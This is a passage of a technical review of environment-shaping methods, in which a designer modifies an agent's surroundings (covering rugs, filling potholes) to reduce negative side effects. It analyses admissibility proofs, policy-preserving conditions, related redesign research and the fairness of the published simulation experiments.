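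The definition of robust shaping also has a gap. Unlike proper shaping, it doesn't require the actor to be able to finish its task. If no policy is within the slack, for instance because somebody has locked the actor in a cage, then it is trivially true that every policy within the slack is harmless. Robust shaping is best read as also requiring admissibility.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* proves that the algorithm always produces admissible shaping. The algorithm first records E₀ as the best room, E*, and its penalty as n. It then replaces E* only if the actor has returned trajectories for the new room, which shows that the actor can complete the task there within the slack, and the new room's penalty is lower than n. Since n starts at the penalty in E₀ and can only fall, the final penalty can't be higher than the original. The algorithm therefore returns either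 E₀, which is admissible by definition, or a room that satisfies both conditions.

This guarantees that shaping won't make things worse. An algorithm that never changed the room would also meet this guarantee, so showing that shaping helps requires other evidence.

The proof assumes that the designer knows the actor's exact policy and that the budget covers every modification. Admissibility doesn't really depend on the second assumption, because a smaller budget only means trying fewer modifications, and each room still has to pass the same two checks. The first assumption is essential. Suppose the robot's original route dirties one square of rug, for a penalty of 5, and a fence sends it past an antique vase with a penalty of 60. The robot slides sideways and hits the vase in one run out of ten, so the expected penalty is 6. A designer who watches five runs has a 59% chance of seeing no collision,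 and would then estimate the penalty at 0 and accept a room that is worse than the original.

The actor also needs to solve its planning problem exactly, or at least with a known margin of error. Otherwise, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out, it is hard to verify whether a modification violates the slack.

The algorithm doesn't guarantee proper shaping, and Saisubramanian and colleagues give two reasons. First, Ω may not contain a modification that brings the penalty within the tolerance. If the robot crosses two rugs and the list has a sheet for each but no entry for both, one rug will always get dirty. Second, the modification may cost more than it is worth. If crossing the rug carried a penalty of only 3 and removing it cost 4.8, the designer would do better to accept the dirt. These aren't faults in the algorithm, because no method could do better with the same list and costs.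 The example with the fence and the vase shows a third reason, which is a fault in the algorithm. It can stop before trying a modification that is both effective and worth its cost.

### When a modification leaves the policy alone

Many of these difficulties disappear when a modification is policy-preserving, because the designer has already seen how the actor will behave. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this. Let F be all the features of the environment, F_P the features that the actor's policy depends on, and F_D the features that the designer's modification changes. They prove that the modification is policy-preserving if

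F_D = F \ F_P

which means that the designer changes exactly those features that the actor doesn't use. In the box-pushing room, F_P includes which squares the robot can enter, and F_D might include whether a rug has a sheet over it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the modification satisfies the condition but the actor's policy changes anyway. The actor always computes an optimal policy for its task, so its policy can change only if at least one feature in F_P changes. But the designer changed only features outside F_P, which is a contradiction.

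If every feature in F_P keeps its value, the actor has the same states, transition probabilities and rewards as before, so it solves the same planning problem and computes the same policy. This is guaranteed only if the actor has a fixed rule for choosing between equally good policies, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note. Otherwise, a robot with two 10-move routes, one over the rug and one past a vase, might switch to the vase route after someone covers the rug, even though nothing in its model has changed.

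The proof only needs F_D and F_P to have no features in common. The stated condition is stronger, because it requires the designer to change every feature the actor ignores. For example, a person who covers a rug doesn't also have to repaint the walls. The result therefore holds for any modification that stays outside F_P, however small, which matters because environment shaping is meant to be modest.

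A policy-preserving modification therefore satisfies even a slack of 0, and shaping is admissible if the algorithm selects one. According to *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, the same holds for several actors that share a model, with each keeping its policy regardless of its start and goal. For example, a road authority has to check each car's new route after lowering the speed limit, but not after filling a pothole.

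These guarantees apply to the route the actor plans, and it may perform worse in the real room. If a thick protective sheet makes the robot's wheels spin, the robot will keep the same policy, because its model doesn't include sheets, but it may take longer or get stuck. So the claim that the actor loses nothing also depends on the modification not affecting the task in ways the model leaves out.

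Saisubramanian and colleagues also explain when a policy-preserving modification prevents side effects. At a minimum, a harmful arrangement must have zero probability *given the actor's policy*. Moving the rug away from the robot's route achieves this because the robot never meets it. For robust shaping, the harmful arrangement must have zero probability whatever the actor does. Removing or covering the rug meets this condition. The 2021 version of this second condition applied to every arrangement of features, harmful or not, so no room could satisfy it. The 2022 version applies only to arrangements whose penalty exceeds the tolerance.

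The designer often can't tell whether a modification is policy-preserving, because that depends on F_P, which depends on the actor's model, and the designer doesn't see the model. Two box-pushing robots might look identical even though only one records the type of surface it is on. Covering the rug could change that robot's route without affecting the other's. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments with the feedback method, the robot's state did include the surface type.

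The designer can compare the actor's trajectories before and after a trial. If they match, the policy is probably unchanged, at least in the states that the samples cover. But the actor has already re-planned by then, and avoiding new planning is one of the main advantages of a policy-preserving modification. A manufacturer could solve this by publishing a list of the features that its robot plans with. The designer would need only that list, not the robot's rewards or transition probabilities.

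### The exchange as a game

In the game that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe, the designer's strategies are the modifications in Ω, with U as the payoff, and the actor's strategies are its policies, with its task reward as the payoff. For the designer, the best responses to a policy π are

b_D(π) = {ω ∈ Ω : U_π(ω) ≥ U_π(ω′) for every ω′ ∈ Ω}

and for the actor, the best responses to a room E are

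b_A(E) = {π ∈ Π : V^π(s₀) ≥ V^π′(s₀) for every π′ ∈ Π, and V^π₀(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≤ δ_A}

where Π is the set of all the actor's policies and π₀ is its optimal policy in the original room. In words, the actor picks the best policy for the room as it now stands, provided that this policy is within the slack. Neither player needs to randomize, because a finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

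The second set can be empty. With a slack of 2.5, the best policy in the fenced room takes 14 moves, which violates the slack, and the fence blocks the shorter routes, so the actor has no best response. The algorithm handles this by letting the actor return no trajectories, which in effect vetoes the designer's change.

Best responses also explain why the designer crosses each modification off the list. Suppose the slack is 5 in the room where the fence sends the robot past the vase, and the only modifications are adding the fence and moving the vase. The designer responds to the dirty rug by adding the fence, and the robot responds by knocking over the vase. The designer then moves the vase, but each trial starts from the original room, so the fence is gone and the robot crosses the rug again. If the fence were still on the list, the designer would choose it again, and the two players would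 repeat these moves forever. Crossing it off ends the exchange after two trials, and the algorithm returns the fenced room with a penalty of 5.

When there is no vase, the exchange does settle, but it can settle on more than one room. In the fenced room, the penalty is 0, so the designer has no reason to make another change, and the robot is already taking its best route. The same is true of the room with the covered rug. With a slack of 5, both rooms are stable, although the robot's route is 4 moves shorter in one than in the other. Which room the players end up with depends on which change the designer tries first.

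*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* shows that the problem induces an extensive-form game with incomplete information. In an extensive-form game, the players move in turn, so one can draw the game as a tree. The proof is a short sketch that identifies these properties directly from the algorithm, and the 2022 article repeats it.

The 2021 paper then applies the Harsanyi transformation, a standard way to handle unknown payoffs. A fictional player called Nature first assigns each player a type, which fixes that player's available actions and payoffs. Each player knows its own type and has a probability distribution over the other's. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that the game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a combination of strategies and beliefs in which each player always does what is best given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs from the other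 player's moves using Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

The 2022 article omits this claim, and the algorithm does not depend on it. The designer assigns no probabilities to how the actor might re-plan and assumes that the actor's policy will stay the same. The actor has no beliefs about the designer. So even if an equilibrium exists, there is no reason to expect these two players to reach it.

The equilibrium claim suggests how a better designer would behave. Suppose the designer thinks there is a probability p that the fence will send the robot into the vase, at a penalty of 5. The fence then has an expected utility of 13.8 − 5p, while the sheet guarantees 12.6, so the sheet is better when p is above 0.24. A designer with even a rough idea of where the robot might go could therefore avoid some bad modifications that the present algorithm can identify only by trying them. Saisubramanian and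 colleagues mention game-theoretic approaches as possible future work.

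## How shaping differs from other ways of redesigning an environment

Several other lines of research change an agent's environment to get better results. Most try to make the agent better at its task, or its behaviour easier for an observer to follow. Environment shaping tries to prevent damage that the task doesn't take into account, so it favours different changes, and whoever makes them needs different knowledge.

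### Creatures that adapt their own surroundings

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh gives a general account of how animals and people redesign their surroundings in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996). He starts from the observation that no creature can be good at everything. A body built for speed on flat ground is unlikely to also be agile on rocks, but a creature that can clear a path through the rocks makes better use of the body it already has.

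Kirsh represents a task as a directed graph. Each node is a state in which the creature has a choice to make, and each link is an action that leads to another state. The graph also has a starting state, one or more goal states, a consequence function that gives the result of each action, and a measure of cost such as time or energy. A creature can redesign the task in several ways:

- **Removing start states.** A beaver passes over a stream that would be too hard to dam. Routine maintenance, such as clearing rotting vegetation out of a burrow, also keeps difficult states from arising.
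- **Changing the available actions.** A New Caledonian crow makes a hooked twig and can then reach insects deep inside a hole.
- **Changing the consequences.** A lion climbs a hill to see how a herd is arranged before attacking it. The herd stays the same, but the lion now has a better estimate of what each attack would yield, which Kirsh counts as a change in the distances between states.
- **Adding choices.** With a stone hammer, a chimpanzee can open nuts that were too hard before, so its graph gains new states.

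How we classify the sheet, the fence and the filled pothole depends on whose graph we draw. In the robot's graph, the fence removes links, because the robot can no longer move onto the squares behind it, but the sheet changes nothing. The user's graph also records whether the rug is clean, so there the sheet changes the consequence of crossing the rug. Filling a pothole similarly changes the consequence of driving over it from a jolt to a smooth ride, but the car's graph stays the same if its model has no entry for potholes.

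None of these changes removes a start state in the narrow sense, because environment shaping keeps the agent's start and goal fixed. But Kirsh uses the term more broadly, counting the sticks and feathers lying around a nest site as part of the bird's initial state. In that sense, any rearranging the user does before the robot sets out changes the initial state.

Kirsh also describes changes that leave the graph intact and only make thinking easier. In one number game, players take turns picking cards and try to collect three that add up to 15. If they lay the cards out in a magic square, they can look for a winning line, as in noughts and crosses, instead of doing sums. The sheet also leaves the robot's graph intact, but it saves the robot no work and benefits only the user.

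This is the main difference from Kirsh's examples, in which the creature that makes the change usually gains from it and knows the task from doing it. Kirsh recognizes that a change can help with one task and harm another. For example, leaving a good nutcracking stone in a convenient place makes it easier to crack nuts, but may also alert predators. A chimpanzee has reason to weigh these effects because both affect it, but the box-pushing robot loses nothing when the rug gets dirty, so someone else has to weigh the effects of what it does.

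### Environments evolved for a fixed robot

In *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection*, Sipper (2001) used a computer to redesign a simulated robot's environment and left the robot's program unchanged. The program steered the small robot towards light. Sipper put the robot in a walled area one metre square and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best of many candidate solutions, to place lamps that would draw the robot to a chosen spot.

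In one experiment, the algorithm had to minimize travel time and the number of lamps, with the walls fixed. Over 54 runs, the best layouts averaged a score of 806, where lower is better, and some of them led the robot into a wall. Sipper then let the algorithm move the five inner walls too. The average fell to 351 over 50 runs, and every layout needed only one lamp, because the algorithm had moved the walls out of the robot's way.

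The score did not penalize moving walls. In a real home, moving walls would be a drastic way to save a robot some time, which shows why the designer's utility in environment shaping includes the cost of each modification. The score depended only on how well the robot reached its destination. If there had been a rug on the floor, a layout that sent the robot across it would have scored as well as one that kept the rug clean.

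The algorithm worked without analyzing the robot's program, but it needed a simulator. Each run tested 20,000 layouts, 100 in each of 200 generations, and took about 75 minutes. People can't test that many layouts in a real living room, so environment shaping relies on a short list of modifications and a person who can guess their effects.

### Redesign in planning research

Like environment shaping, planning research usually separates the party that redesigns the environment from the agent. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, attribute the general problem of environment design to a 2009 paper by Zhang, Chen and Parkes. In this problem, an interested party makes a minimal set of changes to an environment to affect another agent's decisions. The party and the agent may be cooperating, competing or indifferent to each other.

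The fence fits this description, but the protective sheet doesn't, because it leaves all the robot's decisions unchanged. Environment shaping is therefore not simply a special case of environment design. Some of its best modifications are policy-preserving, and a theory about influencing decisions gives no reason to make them.

Much of the research on environment design has concerned goal recognition. In goal recognition design, which Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced in 2014, the interested party is an observer who wants to identify an agent's goal as early as possible. The usual measure is the largest number of steps the agent can take, while following a good plan, without revealing its goal.

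Pozanco and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in the middle of the bottom row of a grid, which may be heading for the top left or the top right corner. It can move up four times before the observer can tell which. If the observer blocks the first move up, the robot has to turn left or right immediately, and the measure falls from four to zero. Either corner is still six moves away, so the fence doesn't lengthen the robot's route, but it doesn't protect anything either. If there were a rug in front of each corner, the robot would still dirty one of them, and the observer would only know sooner which one.

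To choose the block, the observer has to know every goal the agent might have and the plans it might follow to reach each one. In environment shaping, the designer already knows the goal and needs to find out which route the agent takes and what it damages on the way.

Before proposing environment shaping, Zilberstein worked on a cooperative version of environment design called equi-reward utility maximizing design, which he, Keren and others published in 2017. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) describes it as a search for the highest utility that the agent and the designer share. The designer therefore needs to know their shared objective and how each change would affect the agent's ability to achieve it.

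Environment shaping is needed because the user cares about something that the robot's objective leaves out. If the user in the rug example cared only about the robot's objective, a quick delivery, covering the rug would be wasted effort. A fence would be worse because it would lengthen the route. The most useful change might be to move a sofa out of the robot's way.

Kulkarni and colleagues arrange a room to make a robot's behaviour easier to understand. Like shaping, this serves a human interest that the robot's task leaves out, but it addresses the observer's surprise, so the designer has to know what people expect the robot to do. The designer can make the expected behaviour easier for the robot, or change the room so that people expect something different. Neither necessarily protects the rug, because a robot that dirties it every day is easy to understand if people expect that.

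Pozanco and colleagues' method comes closer to environment shaping because it accepts any objective that can be calculated from the agent's plans. One of their objectives could help an airport that wants passengers to walk past the shops. Another keeps an agent away from dangerous places. In the grid with two corners, a robot bound for one corner can pass within two moves of the other, and removing a few of its moves forces it onto a route that stays further away. A user could also treat a vase as the dangerous place.

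However, the method changes an environment only by removing actions. It can fence off a rug but can't cover it, so if rug covers the whole floor, it can't keep the robot off the rug without stopping the delivery. It also requires only that the agent's goals remain reachable, so it would allow a redesign that made the robot's route ten times longer. The slack in environment shaping would normally rule that out.

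The method also needs a complete model of the agent's planning problem, with no uncertainty about the results of actions. Even with such a model, the search is hard because there are so many combinations of actions to remove. Pozanco and colleagues ran the method on 2,400 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each. It found an improvement in about 16% of the problems about revealing or hiding goals and plans, and in 27.5% of those about distance, although some of the other problems may have had no possible improvement. A user who lists a few sensible modifications avoids most of this search but may leave out the best one.

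### Replacing questions with a model of what people expect

Sikes and colleagues criticize environment shaping for how much human intervention it requires. They instead propose giving a planning program a model of what the human expects and letting the program choose how to modify the environment.

In their example, somebody asks a robot to water plants in a greenhouse and expects it to use a watering pail, not knowing that it can use a hose. The robot uses the hose because that is the most efficient plan, and splashes the hot lamps above the plants. The lamps shatter and the greenhouse catches fire. Moving the pail closer, removing the hose or putting protective covers on the lamps could have prevented this. The covers work much like the sheet over the rug.

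To measure such mismatches, Sikes and colleagues describe each state as the set of facts that are true in it. The goal state divergence is the set of facts that are true in either the final state the human expects or the one the robot produces, but not in both:

GSD = s_H Δ s_R

Suppose the human expects "plants watered" and "lamps intact", and the outcome is "plants watered" and "fire burning". The two states differ in "lamps intact" and "fire burning", so the size of the divergence is 2.

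A model of the human's beliefs doesn't determine which plan the human has in mind, since several may lead to the goal. The program therefore calculates the largest and smallest possible divergence between any plan in the human's model and any plan in the robot's, by setting up a single planning problem. The planner constructs a plan in the human's model, then one in the robot's, and then compares the two end states fact by fact. If every agreement carries a very high penalty, the solution with the lowest total penalty has the largest possible divergence. Penalizing disagreements instead gives the smallest.

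The program then looks for the fewest modifications that bring both numbers within chosen limits. In the version that Sikes and colleagues tested, each modification adds one fact to the initial state or removes one from it. The program tries single modifications first, then pairs, and so on, until the smallest divergence is zero and the largest is within its limit.

Using a human model has advantages over asking a person to judge each arrangement of the room. Once the model is built, the program can reuse it for other tasks, and several people with similar beliefs may be able to share it. If the largest possible divergence is zero, the robot is also guaranteed to end up in the state the human expected, whichever plan it follows. Robust shaping gives a similar guarantee, but only for policies within the slack.

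The guarantee can require more drastic changes than necessary, because it covers every plan, including absurd ones. If someone moves the hose to the far end of the greenhouse, there is still a plan in which the robot fetches it. Sikes and colleagues acknowledge that, judged by these limits alone, only removing the hose completely would rule out its use. In environment shaping, moving the hose would be enough if the robot then chose the pail.

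The method also requires the program to have full models of both the robot and the human, and Sikes and colleagues take the human model as given. They cite existing methods for learning such models, but these need information from people, so some of the human effort moves to an earlier stage. They also assume that both models use the same set of facts. In the rug example, the robot's own model contains no fact about whether the rug is clean, so somebody would have to add it to the program's copy and specify that pushing a box across the rug makes it dirty. Anyone who can do that has already identified the side effect, which is the user's job in environment shaping.

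A more basic problem is that people can expect things they don't want. If the user knows that the robot always dirties the rug, there is no divergence even though the rug gets dirty. The measure also counts every fact equally. If the robot waters the plants safely but leaves a wet floor and the hose out, the outcome differs from the human's expectation in two facts, the same number as in the fire example. In environment shaping, the designer can give the fire a much higher penalty than the wet floor and the hose.

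Sikes and colleagues measured only how long the calculations take. They took problems from five standard planning benchmarks and created each "human" model by deleting five random facts from the robot's initial state, which ensured that a set of five modifications would solve the problem. Their program was faster than one that went through all possible modifications. It took 74 seconds instead of 387 on one block-stacking problem, and 33 seconds instead of 50 on one delivery problem. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether the method would prevent unpleasant surprises for people.

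### Shaping an environment for training

Some researchers use "environment shaping" to mean changing a training environment so that an agent learns faster or better. In *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2020), an expert changes the rewards, the transition probabilities or both. The agents use reinforcement learning, which means they find a good policy by trying actions and receiving rewards.

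The expert groups the many states of the original environment into a smaller number of abstract ones, and needs to know a good policy for these. The next step is to build a simplified environment in which this policy is clearly better than any other, and then translate the result back into the original states. What the agent learns there also has to work in the original environment, M. If a policy π is within ε of the best possible value in the shaped environment, it must satisfy

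|V*_M(s) − V^π_M(s)| ≤ c·ε

in every state s, where V*_M is the best value in the original environment and c is a constant. In words, π must also be nearly optimal in the original.

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents based on large language models, but uses the term "reshaping". A program identifies an agent's weaknesses from its successes and failures, then adds a layer of software to the training environment that targets them. For a household task of putting a clean mug on a desk, it might hide the mug in a drawer so that the agent has to learn to search. The program then runs the agent again to check that the task is still possible and suitably difficult. Agents trained this way scored up to 9.0 percentage points higher on tasks they hadn't seen than agents trained in the original environments.

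Environment design for training also alternates between watching the agent and changing its surroundings, much like the shaping algorithm. However, it aims to help the agent learn rather than to prevent side effects. The training changes are temporary, and they succeed if the agent does well after they are removed. In shaping against side effects, a protective sheet over a rug has to stay because the agent learns nothing about the rug. The two fields also define the environment differently. Kamalaruban and colleagues count the reward function as part of the environment, whereas in research on side effects, changing a robot's rewards is a standard example of fixing the agent.

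### Where the environment ends and the agent begins

A change to an agent's planning problem doesn't prove that somebody has changed the agent. In the formal model in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, the designer changes the configuration, while the actions, transition probabilities and rewards belong to the actor. But the actor plans for whatever configuration it receives. A fence, for example, is part of the environment, but it changes the actor's transition probabilities because a move onto a blocked square no longer succeeds.

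Suppose a road authority lowers the speed limit on a road with potholes, so a self-driving car can no longer choose the action "move fast". Kirsh would count this as a change to the environment, because he defines a task environment relative to the actions available in it. Pozanco et al. and Huang et al. also define an environment to include the set of actions. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein put the set of actions in the actor's model instead, but they still let the designer choose a lower speed limit.

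Whether a change counts as environment shaping depends on what someone has to alter. If a car's program already reads and obeys speed limits, the authority only has to alter a sign or a road map, and the new limit applies to every car that passes. This is environment shaping. If the manufacturer caps the car's speed in its software, the car may drive in exactly the same way, but the change is an agent-side fix. The pothole sensor that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein offered to survey participants is closer to an agent-side fix, since it gives the car new information and leaves the road as it was. Unlike filling a pothole, changing a speed limit works only if the car obeys it.

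A no-go line is harder to classify. Suppose the user draws a line around the rug on the robot's map, and the robot treats it as a wall. Like the road authority, the user has changed the map but not the program. In the formal model, the line can be identical to a fence, with the same configuration file, new route and remaining penalty. The only difference is the effort, since drawing a line takes a few seconds.

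A line drawn on a robot's map doesn't change the room. A second robot with its own map would drive straight over the rug. The first robot would too if it misjudged its position by half a metre, whereas a real fence would stop it. If environment shaping means changing an agent's surroundings, the line is better described as a constraint on one robot, an agent-side fix that the user can make without an engineer. The case is less clear if a whole fleet plans with the same map, because the line then applies to every robot in the fleet, much as a speed limit applies to every driver.

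With the line, as with environment shaping, the robot doesn't have to know about rugs and nobody has to retrain it. But the line can't replace the sheet, because the robot has to take a detour, which may exceed the slack. And when rug covers the whole floor, a line around it leaves the robot nowhere to go.

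## What the simulations tested and found

Saisubramanian and colleagues used two simulated grid worlds to test whether shaping reduces side effects, one with a box-pushing robot and one with a self-driving car. A program played the designer, and no people took part. The program had the penalties, the list of modifications and their costs from the start.

### The two grid worlds

The box-pushing room is the 15-by-15 grid described earlier, with the same penalty of 5 for pushing the box over the rug or knocking over the vase. The designer can choose from 24 modifications, such as covering the rug, removing it, moving the vase to a corner, and blocking access to the rug and vase. Moving the vase costs 1, and the other costs are the same as in the rug example.

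The driving world is a 25-by-15 grid with potholes. The car's state contains only its location, and the car can move in four directions at either of two speeds. The car minimizes a total that rises by 1 for each fast move and 2 for each slow one, so it has no reason to slow down for a pothole. The side-effect penalty for driving fast is 2 over a shallow pothole and 5 over a deep one, where it may damage the car. Driving slowly over either does no harm.

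The designer in this world is the road authority, which divides the grid into four zones. It can lower the speed limit in a zone, which removes the car's "move fast" action there and costs 0.5 for each pothole in the zone. It can also fill potholes at a cost of 2 each. The authority has eight possible modifications in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* and twelve in Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 article, because in the latter it can also fill the deep potholes in a single zone.

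The experiments used these settings, with slack given as a percentage of the cost of the best route in the original environment:

| Experiment | Slack δ_A | Tolerance δ_D | Budget b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, both full papers | 0 | 0 | 3 of 24 |
| Box pushing, extended abstract | 25% | 0 | 3 of 24 |
| Driving, one car (2022) | 25% | 0 | 4 of 12 |
| Driving, 10 to 300 cars (2021) | 25% for each car | 0 | 4 of 8 |

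The two box-pushing settings allow different amounts of slack. A slack of 0 rules out most fences, while a slack of 25% lets a ten-move route become up to 2.5 moves longer. The extended abstract's setting also leaves out the vase, so the only side effect is a dirty rug.

The results are averages over 100 trials of planning and execution. Neither full paper gives the number of room or road layouts used in those trials, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on where the rug and potholes were.

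### What shaping was compared with

The simplest baseline is to do nothing. The agent follows its original policy, and nobody changes the environment or gives it feedback.

The simulations also compared exhaustive shaping, which considers every modification on the list (though it rarely has to try them all), with budgeted shaping, which first prunes the list to b entries.

The remaining baseline uses feedback from a simulated person, who watches the agent follow its optimal route and approves or disapproves each action, up to 500 judgements in total. The agent then disables the disapproved actions and plans again. If the new policy exceeds the slack, the agent goes back to its original policy.

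The 2021 paper tests two kinds of feedback learner. One disables only the actions that the person disapproved of. The other also uses the person's judgements to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It then disables further actions that the classifier predicts will cause side effects. The 2022 article describes only a learner with a predictive model.

### Results in the box-pushing room

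Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the designer needed to watch at most five trajectories to find a policy-preserving modification that avoided the side effect. This held both in rooms where the robot could have avoided the side effect without the modification and in rooms where it couldn't. The robot's performance on its task didn't suffer, which a slack of 0 guarantees.

The budgeted version did about as well as the exhaustive one and usually needed fewer trials. With two trajectories, each version tried one modification. With five, ten or twenty, the exhaustive version tried two and the budgeted version one. With fifty or a hundred, the exhaustive version tried six and the budgeted version three.

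Saisubramanian and colleagues describe this as a 50% reduction in evaluations. But at the larger samples, the budgeted version tried three modifications because its limit, b, was three, so the size of the reduction mostly reflects the choice of b. The more useful finding is that three well-chosen modifications out of 24 were enough.

The number of trials rises with the number of trajectories, which is odd because a designer who knows more about the robot should need fewer attempts. Neither paper explains this. One possible reason is that larger samples include more of the robot's rare slides, which raise the estimated penalty and change the order in which the designer tries modifications. If the designer tries fences earlier as a result, each fence that lengthens the route wastes a trial when the slack is 0. Small samples might also lead the designer to miss some of the remaining damage and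 stop too early, but that would not fit the report that five trajectories were enough to avoid the side effect altogether.

### Results on the road

With one car and a slack of 25%, exhaustive shaping avoided the side effects after the designer had watched ten trajectories. Budgeted shaping reduced the penalty as the number of trajectories grew, but never brought it to zero.

The likely cause is the pruning step, which can drop the more effective of two similar modifications because it costs more. In the box-pushing room, several of the 24 modifications probably solve the problem equally well, so dropping most of them does little harm. The road authority's options are less interchangeable, since lowering the speed limit in one zone does nothing about a pothole in another.

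Saisubramanian and colleagues also varied the slack from 0 to 25% and the tolerance from 0 to 25% of the original penalty, with 100 trajectories each time. More slack reduced the side effects, and 25% slack eliminated them at every tolerance tested. The penalty was already much lower with 15% slack and a tolerance of at least 15%. The slack must have caused this drop, because a higher tolerance can only make the designer stop sooner. The cost of the car's journey also depended mainly on the slack and hardly at all on the tolerance.

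Slack matters here because a lower speed limit slows the car. Lowering the limit along the whole route would double the journey's cost, from 1 to 2 per move. A slack of 25% therefore permits slow driving on only about a quarter of the route, unless the car can go around the slow zone. Lowering the limit everywhere, one item on the authority's list, could not have passed at any slack in the experiment.

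Filling potholes, by contrast, needs no slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose a slack of 25%, reasoning that the car has to slow down or take a longer route to avoid the side effects, but it needs to do neither if the authority fills the potholes. The penalty still depended strongly on slack, so filling probably often cost more than it saved. For example, suppose the grid has ten potholes and the car crosses one deep and two shallow ones, for a penalty of 9. Filling all ten costs 20, which is worthwhile only if the authority spreads the cost over three or more journeys. The 2022 article spreads costs over multiple journeys but doesn't give the number. A larger number would make filling more attractive and slack less important.

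### Up to 300 cars

The 2021 paper also tests shaping with 10 to 300 cars, each with a random start and destination. The designer watches 100 trajectories from every car and adds up their penalties. Shaping substantially reduces the total penalty as the number of cars grows.

The two versions of shaping took about the same time for up to 100 cars. With 300 cars, the exhaustive version took 752 seconds on average and the budgeted version took 491, about 35% less. These are computing times, which exclude the time a real authority would need to observe traffic or put up signs.

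Feedback sometimes did about as well as shaping when there were few cars. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein consider it impractical because somebody would have to oversee each car and judge its actions individually. At 500 judgements per car, a fleet of 300 needs up to 150,000. But shaping used 100 complete trajectories per car, or 30,000 journeys in the original environment alone. An authority with a map of the potholes could have a computer check those journeys, but the computer could also use the map to approve or disapprove the cars' actions. The need for oversight is therefore a weaker reason to prefer shaping than it first appears. Shaping still has another advantage with a large fleet, because one filled pothole helps every car that passes.

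Adding up the penalties car by car also leaves out any harm that the cars cause only in combination. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with robots that do little or no damage alone but cause side effects together. Its method calculates how much each robot contributed to the joint penalty, so that each can learn from its own share. The shaping experiments contain no such case, so their designer could judge each car as if it were alone on the road.

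### Feedback with the right features

In the 2022 article, feedback fails in both grid worlds where it is compared with environment shaping. Feedback works in extensive experiments reported in the first half of the same article, but the learner in those experiments has advantages that the feedback baseline lacks. The experiments build on *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020).

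The agent's most important advantage is that its state includes the cause of the side effect. The box-pushing robot's state records the type of surface it is on. The penalty is 10 for pushing the box over one kind of surface and 5 for another. The car splashes water when it drives fast through puddles, for a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Its state records both puddles and pedestrians. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested five layouts of each world, all on 15-by-15 grids.

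The agent first collects information about side effects, then trains a random forest to predict the penalty of each action, and finally plans again with the predictions. The experiments compared several ways of collecting the information:

| Source of information | What the agent receives | Result with avoidable side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction with 500 queries |
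| Strict approval | Disapproval of every harmful action | Large reduction with 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | Disapproval of severely harmful actions only | Weaker, because it misses mild side effects |
| Corrections | A better action whenever the person stops the agent | Needed few samples, but constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | Complete runs by a person, to compare with its own | Did not always reduce side effects |
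| Exploration | Penalties for actions it tries in a simulator | Learned enough in a reasonable number of runs |

The demonstrations were less useful because they contained few examples of harmful actions and nothing about places the person didn't visit. The agent also assumed that any action of its own that differed from the person's was harmful, although a state may have several harmless actions.

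The agent in these experiments also had enough slack. To set it, Saisubramanian and colleagues disabled every harmful action, solved the planning problem again, and took the difference between the old and new values. In the rug example, the route around the rug takes 14 moves instead of 10, so the slack is 4. When the side effects were avoidable, the calculated slack was typically within 15% of the cost of the task. No amount of slack can prevent unavoidable side effects, so the researchers set it at 15% for those. Most kinds of feedback still reduced the penalty. Strict approval did worse than before because it doesn't distinguish mild harm from severe harm, which matters when a robot can't avoid every bad surface.

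Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed the surface type, the puddles and the pedestrians from the agent's state, and performance got worse. The box-pushing robot could now learn only from whether it was pushing the box. It had to predict the same penalty for pushing the box over a rug as over bare floor, so it had no reason to go around the rug. The car could learn only from its speed. If it learned that fast driving was sometimes harmful, it could not learn where, and might slow down on a dry road.

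### Whether the comparison is fair

Saisubramanian and colleagues say feedback failed in the box-pushing comparison because the new policy exceeded the slack and the agent's state was too limited. Both problems come from the test's setup.

With a slack of 0, even a robot that learns perfectly from feedback usually fails. Suppose it learns exactly where the rug is and finds the 14-move route around it. That route is 4 moves too long, so the robot still crosses the rug. Feedback can succeed only if there is a clean route as short as the original one, which is never the case when the side effect is unavoidable. The designer can cover the rug whether or not such a route exists, so the test's setup favours shaping.

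The rule for handling slack puts the feedback baseline at a further disadvantage. The baseline disables all the disapproved actions at once, then drops all these restrictions if the resulting route is too long. The method in the first half of the 2022 article looks for the least harmful policy within the slack, so it could at least choose a route that crosses two squares of rug instead of three. Using it as the baseline would have been a stronger test.

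Leaving the rug out of the state is easier to defend. Environment shaping is meant for agents whose models omit the cause of the side effect, so it makes sense to test both methods on such an agent. A robot vacuum cleaner's model, for example, may well not include valuable rugs. But a missing rug feature doesn't necessarily stop a robot from learning to avoid the rug. As *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* points out, the side effect is tied to particular locations, and the robot's state already includes its location. A learner trained on location could learn that pushing a box through a certain area of the room is bad without knowing what a rug is, though it would have to learn again if somebody moved the rug.

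In the experiment with the features removed, the learner trained only on whether the robot was pushing the box, so it ignored location. The shaping papers don't specify which features the baseline's classifier used. If it also ignored location, the comparison understates what feedback can do even with a limited model.

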